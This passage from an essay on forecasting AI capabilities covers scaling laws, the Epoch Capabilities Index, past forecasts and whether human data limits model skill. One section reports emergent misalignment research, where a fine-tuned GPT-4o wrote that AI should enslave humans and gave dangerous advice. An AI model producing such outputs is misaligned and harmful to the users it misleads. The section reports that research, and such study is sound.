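But good tuning did not make long extrapolations reliable. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law several times, each time to a different sample of 128 runs per model size. The fits agreed near the sizes of the trained models but differed widely beyond them, mainly because they gave very different values for *E*, the loss that scaling cannot remove.

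Hoffmann's constants help explain why. For a model with a thousandth of Chinchilla's parameters and data, the formula predicts a loss of 3.69. *E* makes up less than half of that, compared with 87 percent of the loss predicted for Chinchilla itself. Small models therefore provide little information about *E*, which largely determines the loss of a very large model.

### Equal loss, equal abilities

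Lourie and colleagues also rely on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data to the same loss have similar abilities, even if they differ in size, design or training settings. This can hold even when a test's scores rise and fall unpredictably as the loss improves, because models with the same loss are at the same point on that test's irregular curve.

Developers can use this without knowing what the abilities are. If one design needs less compute than another to reach any given level of loss, it also needs less compute to reach any ability that depends on the loss, including abilities nobody has thought of. Lourie and colleagues used this to compare two ways of arranging a network's layers. Small experiments favoured the arrangement that engineers had taken almost three years to settle on.

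The finding leaves room for AI to be unpredictable, because developers may be able to predict a model's loss without knowing what the model will be able to do. They might predict that next year's model will have a loss of 1.81, and that any other model trained to 1.81 on the same data would have much the same abilities. But until someone trains such a model, people may not know what those abilities are.

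Lourie and colleagues mostly assume that the finding holds, and check it on six multiple-choice tests with small models. They kept the random seeds fixed, so their experiments could not detect the differences between seeds that Zhao and colleagues found. The two results are compatible if models with equal loss have the same chance of having each ability, which is close to how Lourie and colleagues describe their graphs.

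The condition about the training data is also strict. Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, trained two series of models on the same text sources, mixed in different proportions. With the same amount of computing, the two series got different scores on HellaSwag and on a set of reasoning problems. They also found that models from different developers could have the same loss but different test scores. When a company changes its training data between models, as companies often do, a record of which abilities went with which loss no longer reliably predicts what the new model can do.

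### What a computing budget can buy

The loss after pretraining also doesn't reflect later training, such as reinforcement learning, which can greatly change the scores. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines how well the best finished models perform for a given amount of pretraining computation, without using the loss.

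Researchers collected scores for about 7,000 model versions on six tests. For each test, they drew an S-shaped curve meant to have 98 percent of the models below it at every level of computing power. The curve represents what a developer could achieve with the best current methods, ignoring a few outliers. At 10²⁴ operations, a little under twice the number used to train Chinchilla, the curve reached 83 percent on a test of following instructions and 54 percent on a set of hard mathematics problems.

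Zhang and colleagues checked whether such curves last by fitting them to models from one period, usually three months, and comparing them with models from the next. On four tests, covering knowledge, science and reasoning, the share of newer models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 percent. The curves also held up fairly well against models from as late as March 2026 that were not on the original leaderboard, except in mathematics.

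The 2-point error is in the share of models below the curve, not in their scores. If 96 percent of the newer models are below the curve instead of the intended 98, the error is 2 points, but twice as many models are above it as there should be. Across the six tests, the average error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a method that drew a flat line, ignoring computing power. The main check is good evidence that the frontier on these tests moved slowly from one quarter to the next. But it covered only amounts of computing power that earlier models had already used, so it doesn't establish that anyone can predict the abilities of a model much larger than any before it.

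In mathematics, by contrast, more of the newer models than expected scored above the old curve at the same computing power. A related calculation, based on model size instead, estimated that the frontier for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3 percent at the start of the data to 94 percent at the end on the hard mathematics problems. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, it rose from 15 to 52 percent. Some of this increase may come from training small models on more text, which takes more computing power at the same parameter count. In the newest models, the mathematics curve moved up mainly at large amounts of computing power.

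A forecast based only on the earliest 13-billion-parameter models would have been badly wrong about mathematics but much less wrong about knowledge. Forecasts based on the same models can therefore be reliable for one kind of ability and useless for another.

### When the method changes

A scaling law describes a particular way of building models. Its constants summarise how well one design, trained in one way on one kind of text, turns computing power into lower loss. A better way of building models changes the constants, and the old models' results contain no information about the new constants.

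Suppose a new training method raised β in Hoffmann's formula from 0.28 to 0.30 and left everything else the same. Chinchilla's predicted loss would fall from 1.94 to 1.87. With the old constants, a developer would need about nine times as much computing power to get the same improvement. More experiments with the old method would make the estimate of 0.28 more precise, but they wouldn't show that a new method could reach 0.30.

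Popper's point about future knowledge applies to these forecasts. Zhang and colleagues say that a new type of training or network design could raise their curves without more computing power. They would detect the change when too many new models score above the old curve, and would then fit a new one, so they could correct the forecast only after the better models exist.

A forecaster can still allow for new methods by measuring how quickly researchers have developed them in the past. This can predict the level of capability if improvements keep coming at a similar rate, but the forecast then depends on researchers' progress as well as on computing power. It also doesn't identify which abilities the next method will improve.

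### Using more than the average loss

Several newer forecasting methods start from the fact that the ordinary loss averages over every token, so a model can improve it by predicting a common phrase as well as by predicting the decisive step of a proof. Ge and colleagues give more weight to the tokens that matter for a particular task. On more than 50 publicly available models and two series of their own, they report a mean squared error of around 0.001, so a typical forecast missed the test score by about three percentage points.

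In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) have a model read expert solutions instead of writing its own. At each token, they record measures such as the model's uncertainty and whether the expert's token was among its five most likely predictions. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still give a high probability to the crucial step after reading the steps before it, so the researchers can measure partial progress while the model's score is still zero.

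They used these figures, which they call proxy metrics, to rank 18 models on difficult tests in mathematics, science and programming. They used four tests to choose how to combine the figures, then tried the combination on two others. The rank correlation with the models' real scores was 0.81, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relationship, compared with 0.36 for ordinary loss on web text. In a separate experiment, they used early results from a training run to predict scores after up to 18 times as much computing. Their predictions had about half the error of existing methods.

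In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to predict test scores instead of choosing a formula. They trained it on 9,504 records of how a test score had changed as a model learned. The network receives the scores from the first 20 percent of a new training run, along with the model's probabilities for individual tokens, and predicts the remaining scores. Across 66 tests, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves, even though the researchers had given the curves the true future loss. The network also worked on tests, and on some types of model, that were not in its training data.

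These results make Lourie's 39 percent seem less likely to be a permanent limit, since some irregular scores can be predicted with better information. But Hu's network works only once a training run has started, and the largest model it was tested on had 12 billion parameters. Patel's rankings compare models that already exist. Neither experiment forecasts a leading model's abilities before its training begins.

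Another approach uses fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on examples of one task. Lourie and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Snell and colleagues on predicting emergent abilities this way. The hope is that a small model that fails at a task will begin to succeed after fine-tuning, which would give early warning that a larger model will succeed without it.

### Abilities that no test covers

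Each of these methods requires someone to choose the task first. Zhang's curves require test scores, Patel's rankings require expert solutions, and fine-tuning requires examples. Hu's network can handle a test that is new to it, but it still needs the model's early scores on that test. None of these methods forecasts an ability for which no test exists.

The overall loss doesn't depend on anyone's choice of tasks, but a rare ability can have almost no effect on it. Suppose an ability affects one token in a million, and learning it raises the model's probability for those tokens from 1 percent to 99 percent. The loss on each of them falls by about 4.6, but the average loss over all the text falls by only 0.0000046. Rounding one exponent in Hoffmann's formula changes the predicted loss by thousands of times that amount, so even an excellent forecast of the loss would not show whether the model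 will have learned the ability.

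## How past forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Scaling laws predict how well a single planned model will perform. People have also forecast the progress of AI as a whole, and we can check some of those forecasts because their dates have passed. The forecasts' accuracy differs for the level, timing and kind of capabilities.

### Measuring the overall level

Checking a forecast of how capable AI will be requires a measure that stays useful for years, and single tests rarely do. A test that every model fails one year may be too easy to tell them apart the next. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, addresses this by combining scores from 41 benchmarks (standard tests with fixed scoring rules) into its Epoch Capabilities Index, according to its *Overview*. Few old models have scores on the newest tests, but enough models have scores on both an easier test and a harder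 one for Epoch AI to work out how the tests compare.

The method comes from education, where examiners sometimes have to compare students who took different exams. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope α:

expected score = 1/(1 + *e*^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability (*C*) equals a benchmark's difficulty (*D*) should score 50 percent, and the slope (α) determines how quickly the score changes around that point. A program finds the values of *C*, *D* and α that best fit all the scores. It doesn't use the models' release dates, developers or computing power, so the method doesn't automatically rate newer models as more capable.

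Epoch set the scale arbitrarily, giving 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025). As with degrees Celsius, only the differences between scores are meaningful.

In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since then. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimates that the pace increased in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15.

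Extending the earlier trend in Epoch's scores in a straight line would have closely predicted the score of Claude Fable 5. The best score rose from 136.6 in September 2024 to 150 in August 2025, a rate of 14.8 points a year. At that rate it would have reached 162.4 by 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Fable 5, which scored 162.5. A match this close is partly luck, since Epoch's margin of error for Fable 5 runs from 159 to 166. This test is also easier than a real forecast, because Epoch has since refitted all the scores using later results.

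The same extrapolation fails if it starts a year earlier. In September 2024 the best model without the new reasoning method scored 132.7. At 8 points a year, Epoch's figure for the earlier pace, the top score would reach 146 in June 2026, which is about 16 points too low. By comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are only 20 points apart. Extending the trend worked while developers were improving one method but failed when they found another, which is also how scaling laws fail.

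Progress may now be speeding up again. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and it scored 174, against a previous record of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The trend of 14.8 points a year gives about 169 for that date, so this score came four or five months early. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, also put it above the trend but caution that it is "just one data point".

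More evidence comes from inside Anthropic, which gave METR access to data on unreleased models. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's own version of the index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR's estimate for well-defined tasks in general is about 2, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the range as 1.3 to 3. Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses.

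Some well-informed people had expected a much smaller speed-up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's own team did not expect a substantial one.

### What a high score is worth

The index measures only performance on benchmarks. According to Infobae, METR warns that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. METR adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. Developers can also train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, and Epoch AI says this weakness also affects the index.

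In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Kelly Hong gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. A forecaster could predict the index correctly and still be badly wrong about how much work companies would hand over to AI.

A single number also hides differences between fields. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave it 166 overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, where the older Claude Fable 5.1 had 167. (Astra's overall score later became 169, because Epoch recalculates every model's score as new results arrive.)

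### Benchmarks that fell within months

Scores on a single benchmark can rise sharply while the index climbs steadily. Under the formula, a model needs to gain about 13 index points to go from an expected score of 20 percent to 80 percent on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles with coloured grids. The same improvement on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, takes about 35 points. At 14 points a year, this takes 11 months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML.

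The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, rose even faster, from about 5 percent in July 2025 to 97.6 percent with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch corrected faulty problems in between, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the errors can't account for a change of that size.

Much of the rise came in the first half of 2026. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 percent early that year, while GPT-5.5 later reached about 75 percent and Claude Fable 5 reached 88 percent. The jump from Opus 4.5 to GPT-5.5 corresponds to a gain of only 8.7 points on the index, from 150 to 158.7, or about seven months of ordinary progress.

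To predict this from the index, forecasters would have needed to know the benchmark's difficulty and slope, which are hard to estimate while every model scores close to zero. By the time scores have risen enough to estimate them, the benchmark may be useful for only a few more months.

The general trend explains very little of the progress on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out. The best score was 0.5 percent in March 2026. Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent under the standard conditions of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 99.9 percent, which the model achieved with extra software for managing its memory.) Over the same months, the best score on the index rose by 8 to 10 points. If ARC-AGI-3 had the same slope as the original ARC-AGI, a 10-point gain would have raised the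 score from 0.5 percent to only about 4 percent. Either ARC-AGI-3 has a far steeper slope or Astra improved at such games much more than it improved in general, and nobody could have predicted either from the index in March.

### Forecasts of dates

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters" (people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting contests) when an AI system would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. The median expert answered 2030 and the median superforecaster 2035. AI reached that level in July 2025.

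The experts had given that outcome a probability of 8.6 percent and the superforecasters 2.3 percent. On the Brier score described earlier, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst, those forecasts get 1.67 and 1.91. An uninformed guess of 50 percent would have scored 0.5. The institute also compared forecasts with results on two general benchmarks of mathematics and knowledge and one of reading long passages. Across all four questions, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 percent, and the superforecasters 9.7 percent.

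This is a poor result, but four questions are a small sample, and they aren't independent. Anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI in 2022 would have got all four wrong for the same reason. This is too little evidence to conclude that experts always underestimate AI.

Some forecasters have expected AI to progress faster than it did. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural networks, predicted that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years. He said people should therefore stop training radiologists, but hospitals still needed them five years later.

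*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is harder to judge. It describes in detail how AI might take over AI research within about two years. The scenario included numbers and dates, so the AI Futures Project could later check it against events, and it found that progress had been slower than forecast. After METR published its assessment of Anthropic in November 2026, Mowshowitz concluded from it that progress was now several months ahead of the scenario.

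Naam also argues, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that *AI 2027* greatly overestimates what AI can do in real research. The scenario relies on METR's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. The best model's time horizon grew very regularly, from about four minutes in 2024 to 17 hours in April 2026, after which METR could no longer measure it accurately. That is eight doublings, according to One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*.

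Naam objects that such tests have to use tasks a computer can mark right or wrong, whereas real work is messier. He compares the forecasts with OpenAI's internal figures on tasks its staff gave to AI. In those figures, the length of task that AI completed 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than in either the scenario or an extension of METR's chart.

Both verdicts on *AI 2027* could be correct, because Mowshowitz is looking at the speed of improvement on well-defined tasks and Naam at the length of messy ones. But a scenario that is ahead of schedule on one measure and far behind on another has not predicted timing well enough to help anyone plan. Unless forecasters agree on the measure in advance, they will still disagree about the result after the date has passed.

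Forecasts can also change before anyone can check them against an outcome. In 2020, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website where thousands of people forecast the same questions, was that the first general AI system would arrive around the middle of the century or later. By July 2026 the median was October 2032, although it had sometimes moved slightly later in between. Neither date has passed, so neither forecast is wrong yet. But a government or company that planned around the 2020 forecast was relying on a judgment that the forecasters have since abandoned.

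### Surprises of kind

Claude Fable 5.2 scored about ten points more on the index than Fable 5.1 had in September. Nobody could have predicted from that gain how much better the new model would be at controlling robots. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, it scored 64.9 percent, compared with 27.6 percent for Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. The new model did better than most AI systems built specifically to control robots, and it improved even on tasks it had not been explicitly trained to do.

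Uneven progress like this is common. One Useful Thing notes that in 30 months AI went from terrible to superhuman at solving math problems but remained poor at writing long texts. Someone who had correctly forecast AI's overall level of ability would still have had to guess which of the two would improve. But people had already thought of all these abilities. For example, somebody had built a test for robot control before any language model was good at it.

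Emergent misalignment is a better example of something few people had thought to look for. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The examples contained nothing about ethics, politics or AI. The team then asked the model about unrelated subjects, and on a selected set of questions it gave answers they called misaligned about 20 percent of the time. For instance, it wrote that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice to someone who was bored. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

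The team also trained a model on the same flawed code, but in these examples the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. That model did not become misaligned, so the code alone can't have caused the change. One plausible explanation is that training strengthened whatever in the network represents an assistant with bad intentions, since such an assistant would be likely to plant a flaw without being asked. Later work at OpenAI supported this by finding a pattern of activity inside a model that was associated with a "toxic persona" and that increased after training of this kind.

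Before publishing, Betley and colleagues gave other researchers a long list of possible experimental results that mixed their real results with invented ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising.

Emergent misalignment is a change in how a model behaves, not a new skill, so it doesn't directly show that abilities are unforeseeable. GPT-4o could already have written those answers if someone had asked it to play a villain. People failed to foresee how far the effects of narrow training would spread. If developers can't tell what else a round of training will change, they can't list everything a model will do afterwards. But within months other researchers were reproducing and explaining the effect, and a developer who now trains a model on subtly harmful examples has good reason to check its behaviour on other tasks.

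### Hindsight and selection

It matters that Betley's team asked before anyone knew the answer, because knowing an outcome makes it seem more predictable. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who were told how it ended judged that ending more likely, given the same facts, than people who weren't told. They also tended to believe they would have seen it coming. The same bias makes a smooth curve through old AI results, including the 14.8-point line above, look like something anyone could have drawn at the time.

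Memory also distorts the record in the other direction. Newspapers report on a network that turns hostile after learning to write bad code, but not on the thousands of training runs that changed only what their developers intended. A collection of surprises therefore can't establish how often AI surprises people. Measuring that would require writing down expectations for many experiments beforehand, including routine ones, and counting how many of those expectations turned out wrong. Famous forecasts are selected in a similar way, since people are more likely to remember a forecast that was spectacularly right or wrong than one that was off by a year.

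Other forecasts can't be proved wrong. "AI will develop abilities that nobody expects" has no date and doesn't specify how unexpected the abilities must be, so any odd result confirms it. A sceptic's claim that AI will never "really" understand anything is just as untestable. Jack Clark's forecast of a 60 percent chance of an AI that can build its own successor by the end of 2028 is much better, because it has a date and a number. Even so, one outcome can't refute a 60 percent forecast. Its Brier score will be 0.32 if the event happens and 0.72 if it doesn't, and neither score would discredit the forecaster. It takes a long series of such forecasts to distinguish skill from luck.

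Researchers can now compare forecasts of the level and timing of AI progress with outcomes over time, though most of the record covers only the past few years. Almost no such record exists for forecasts of what kinds of results will appear, but Betley's survey suggests a way to start one. Before each large experiment, researchers could routinely show colleagues a list of possible results and record how often the actual result was among those they thought unlikely. After some years they would know whether such surprises were becoming more common, though they still couldn't predict the next one.

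## Whether human-written training data sets a ceiling

Premise 3 of the argument is that human-written training data sets no ceiling on a language model's abilities. The case for a ceiling comes from pretraining, where a model's loss is lowest when it gives each possible next word the same probability that people do when they write. If a model finds a better chess move than the one people usually play, and gives it a higher probability than the rate at which people play it, its loss goes up and training pushes it back towards the human move. Better training therefore brings the model closer to copying the people who wrote the text, including their mistakes, and even a perfect copy would be no more skilled than they are.

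The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton hold a version of this view. In a passage that *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) reproduces, they accept that imitating people can give a model many human abilities at a competent level, but doubt that imitation alone can produce superhuman intelligence across many important subjects. Crouse (2025), in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, quotes their claim that in mathematics, coding and science, the knowledge that models extract from human data is "rapidly approaching a limit".

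Human-written training data could set any of three kinds of limit. A limit on *facts* would mean that a model can't know anything that no text contains. A limit on *skill* would mean that it can't do anything better than the people it imitates. A limit on *quantity* would mean that too little human writing is left for models to keep improving by training on more of it.

### Facts that nobody has written down

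A model cannot learn from text how many fish live in a lake that nobody has surveyed. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, in *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024), expect that models will probably have to learn from the world itself, for instance through sensors or experiments, to surpass human knowledge of it.

Human-written text can imply things that nobody has noticed. Tycho Brahe spent decades recording the positions of the planets, and Johannes Kepler later worked out from those records that Mars moves in an ellipse, which Brahe had never written down. New theorems likewise follow from axioms and definitions already in textbooks. The limit on facts therefore excludes only what the existing text neither contains nor implies.

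### Copying a crowd

A language model learns from many people at once, but the argument that human-written data limits its skill treats it as a copy of one person. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Transcendence*, their term for when a model trained only to imitate a group of experts performs better than every one of them.

A model that is the simplest kind of copy provably can't outperform the best person it learned from. Suppose three chess players find the best move in 40, 50 and 60 percent of positions, and a model learns from all three equally. If it makes each move exactly as often as the players do between them, it finds the best move 50 percent of the time, which is the average of their scores. An average can't be higher than the highest score in it. More data or a larger network wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes unlimited data and a network that can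 learn any pattern.

The program that runs a model uses the model's probabilities to pick each word or move, and a setting called the temperature controls how strongly it favors the likelier options. At temperature 1, the program follows the probabilities exactly. At temperature *T*, it raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. If three moves have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the chance of picking the likeliest rises to 66 percent at a temperature of 0.5 and to 99 percent at 0.1. Near zero, the program almost always picks the likeliest move.

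Picking the most likely move amounts to holding a vote, because the model gives each move a probability equal to the share of players who would make it. A majority vote can be right more often than any single voter. Suppose three experts each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70 percent of the time and make independent mistakes. All three are right 0.7³ = 34.3 percent of the time, and exactly two are right 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1 percent of the time, so the majority is right 78.4 percent of the time. With eleven such experts, the majority is right about 92 percent of the time.

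A model trained on one person's answers can outperform that person. Someone who knows the answers but makes random slips in a tenth of cases still gives the right answer most often, so a model that learned from that person alone and always picked the likeliest answer would make no slips.

### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on a database of about a billion games people played on the website Lichess in 2023. They trained networks with 50 million parameters on each of three sets of games, limited to players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The networks learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, and were not given a board, the rules of chess or anyone's rating. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three strengths. A network lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

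At a temperature of 0.001, the network trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 both played at a level of around 1500. The researchers rated the weaker network, the one trained on players up to 1000, at about 1450. By the usual rating formula, it would take about 93 percent of the points against even the strongest of those players. The networks surpassed the players they learned from only at low temperatures, as the theory predicted.

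Lowering the temperature helped most in a few positions. In 100 games against Stockfish's weakest setting, lowering it from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Zhang and colleagues explain that a weak player may play reasonably well until making one serious blunder. Different players make different blunders, so a vote removes many of them.

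The network that had learned from players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. The researchers suggest that these players' choices were too similar, and a vote can't remove a mistake that most of the voters make. They measured how much players' moves varied in common positions, mainly in openings and endgames, and found the least variety in this group. They suggest that a player rated 1000 plays roughly like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000.

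This explanation is plausible, but it rests on only three training sets. None of the networks was rated much above 1500, so a small network that plays without seeing the board may be unable to play much better, whoever it learns from. A rating of 1500 is also modest, since Stockfish's weakest setting is rated about 1550.

Zhang and colleagues also found that lower temperatures improved several language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. But that test didn't compare the models with the people who wrote their training text. The researchers caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise.

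### Shared mistakes

The gain from voting shrinks quickly when experts make the same mistakes. Suppose a shared misconception makes every expert wrong on the same 20 percent of the questions, and each is independently right 87.5 percent of the time on the others. Each expert is still right 70 percent of the time overall, but a majority vote can't be right more than 80 percent of the time, however many experts vote.

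| Number of experts | Majority right if mistakes are independent | Majority right if all share a misconception on 20% of questions | Majority right if all mistakes are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 77% | 70% |
| 11 | 92% | 80% | 70% |

Voting can also reduce accuracy. If eleven experts answer yes-or-no questions independently and each is right only 40 percent of the time, their majority is right about 25 percent of the time.

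When a question has many possible answers, though, a crowd can be right even if few of its members are. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) with a large collection of linked facts about fictional people, places and things, whose names were invented so that the language model couldn't already know the answers. Each simulated expert believed some of the true facts and false versions of the rest, and wrote paragraphs about them. The researchers then trained GPT-2 further on these paragraphs.

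When trained on data from 100 experts who each knew 20 percent of the facts, the model answered more than 80 percent of the questions correctly if it always gave its most likely answer. About 20 experts agreed on each correct answer, while the other 80 were split among many wrong ones. When the model sampled answers at temperature 1, its accuracy was close to a single expert's. Abreu and colleagues call this form of transcendence *skill denoising*, and they describe two others that don't depend on mistakes cancelling out.

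### Learning from specialists

Non-experts often share misconceptions, but experts tend to write more about the subjects they know. A model can benefit by mostly copying lawyers on law and cryptographers on codes. Abreu and colleagues call this *skill selection*.

Suppose a lawyer answers 90 percent of legal questions and 30 percent of cryptography questions correctly, and a cryptographer has the opposite scores. On an equal mix of questions, each gets 60 percent. If the lawyer writes 80 percent of the text about law and the cryptographer writes 80 percent of the text about cryptography, a model that copies the text at temperature 1 gets 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78 percent in both subjects. On the equal mix, it beats both experts without any voting. Zhang's proof doesn't exclude this, because it assumes that every expert is equally likely to have written about any question.

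In the experiments on selection, each simulated expert knew either 1 or 10 percent of the facts, grouped by subject, and every fact was known to at least one expert. With enough experts, the model answered almost every question correctly, which could be nearly a hundred times as many as any expert it learned from could answer. It also did better when the experts kept more strictly to their own subjects.

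### Combining what different people know

*Skill generalisation* means answering a question that none of the experts could answer alone. One expert may know which company a person works for, while another knows which city that company is in. Neither can name the city where the person's employer is based, but a model that learned from both might.

Abreu and colleagues trained a billion-parameter language model on 6 million paragraphs of single facts and 80,000 examples of two-step facts that a single expert knew in full. They then tested it on two-step questions that required facts from two different experts. It answered 34 percent correctly, compared with 20 percent for a method that guesses the most common answer of the right type. The model had learned nearly all the single facts, so most of its errors came from failing to combine them.

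The model's accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-step examples in training, which is a problem in practice because each expert knows a limited number of two-step facts. Describing the single facts in more varied words raised accuracy to 37 percent, while rephrasing the two-step examples made no difference. Letting the model write down the intermediate step before answering raised accuracy to more than 60 percent. Writing down that step turns the task back into skill selection, because each step is something at least one expert knows.

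Abreu and colleagues say their framework doesn't cover "skill discovery", which presumably means learning a skill when no expert had even the separate pieces of it.

### Predicting text and writing it

Another objection to the ceiling is that predicting what someone will write can take more skill than writing it. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. Anyone can write an entry by multiplying two primes, such as 89 and 97 to get 8,633. But the product comes first, so a model has to find its factors to predict what comes next. With large enough primes, no known method could factor the product in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

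Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. Researchers learn their results by running an experiment, but a model reading their paper has to predict those results from the earlier sections. A reporter writes down what happened yesterday, which perhaps nobody could have foreseen. Writers may also spend hours on a page that the model has to predict token by token, with limited computation for each. So a model can continue to lower its loss by becoming better than the writers at working things out.

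Yudkowsky also claimed that a language model's task is "harder than being an actual human". In the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one reader objected that human brains also predict their sensory input, and that doing so perfectly would be just as hard as predicting the internet perfectly. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only to answer people who think a model that learns to imitate human text can't gain abilities that humans lack.

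His narrower claim seems right, but it concerns what training rewards, and a network may not be able to learn everything that training rewards. Another reader saw no reason to think that existing designs, at any realistic size, would come close to perfect prediction. *Process vs. Product* makes the opposite case, arguing that a model trained on finished text without the drafts gets little help in learning how people reached the result. Both arguments can be correct, because the missing work makes predicting text more demanding and also harder to learn.

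A model with superhuman skill at predicting human text would not necessarily write anything superhuman. Yudkowsky compares it to an actress who knows someone so well that she can play their mistakes. She is less error-prone than the person she plays, but the audience still sees the mistakes. The model's extra skill would show mainly where the next words depend on facts about the world rather than on the writer's choices. For example, someone could describe an experiment that nobody has run and ask the model for the results.

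Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agreed in a reply to the essay that such a model would become much smarter than a human in the limit. But he added that the loss alone doesn't determine how a model does its most useful thinking. It might get most of its value from reproducing the steps a human would write down. He also expected AI to change the world long before models got near the limit.

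Yann LeCun has argued that imitation also breaks down over long answers, according to a reader who defended his view in the same discussion. Once a model makes an error that people wouldn't make, it has to continue from text unlike anything it learned from, which makes further errors more likely. If each token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an error the model couldn't recover from, only 37 percent of 1,000-token answers would contain no such error. ChatGPT had this problem with chess in 2023, when it might wrongly write that a queen had been captured and continue as if that were true. Models in 2026 can complete tasks that take people many hours, so they must often avoid or correct such errors, but their training goes well beyond imitation.

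### How much human text is left

The limit on quantity is easier to measure. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that Google's index covers about 250 billion web pages, averaging 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At four bytes per token, that is roughly 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they estimated the total at 510 trillion.

Much of that text is too poor to be useful. The researchers assumed that developers could use 10 to 40 percent of it, after removing duplicates, without much harm to the model. But training on the same text several times can be worth as much as having two to five times more text. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, published with the revised paper in June 2024, combines these adjustments into an "effective stock" of about 300 trillion tokens.

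| Text included | Date of estimate | Trillions of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2022 | about 10 |
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 2024 | 130 (100 to 260) |
| Web pages in search engines | 2024 | 510 (130 to 2,100) |
| The whole web, including closed platforms | 2024 | 3,100 (1,900 to 5,200) |
| Usable public text, counting the value of repetition | June 2024 | about 300 (100 to 1,000) |

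These figures don't fit LeCun's statement that 20 to 30 trillion tokens is close to all the public text on the internet. His number would be about right for the usable part of Common Crawl, which is 13 to 52 trillion tokens if developers keep 10 to 40 percent of it.

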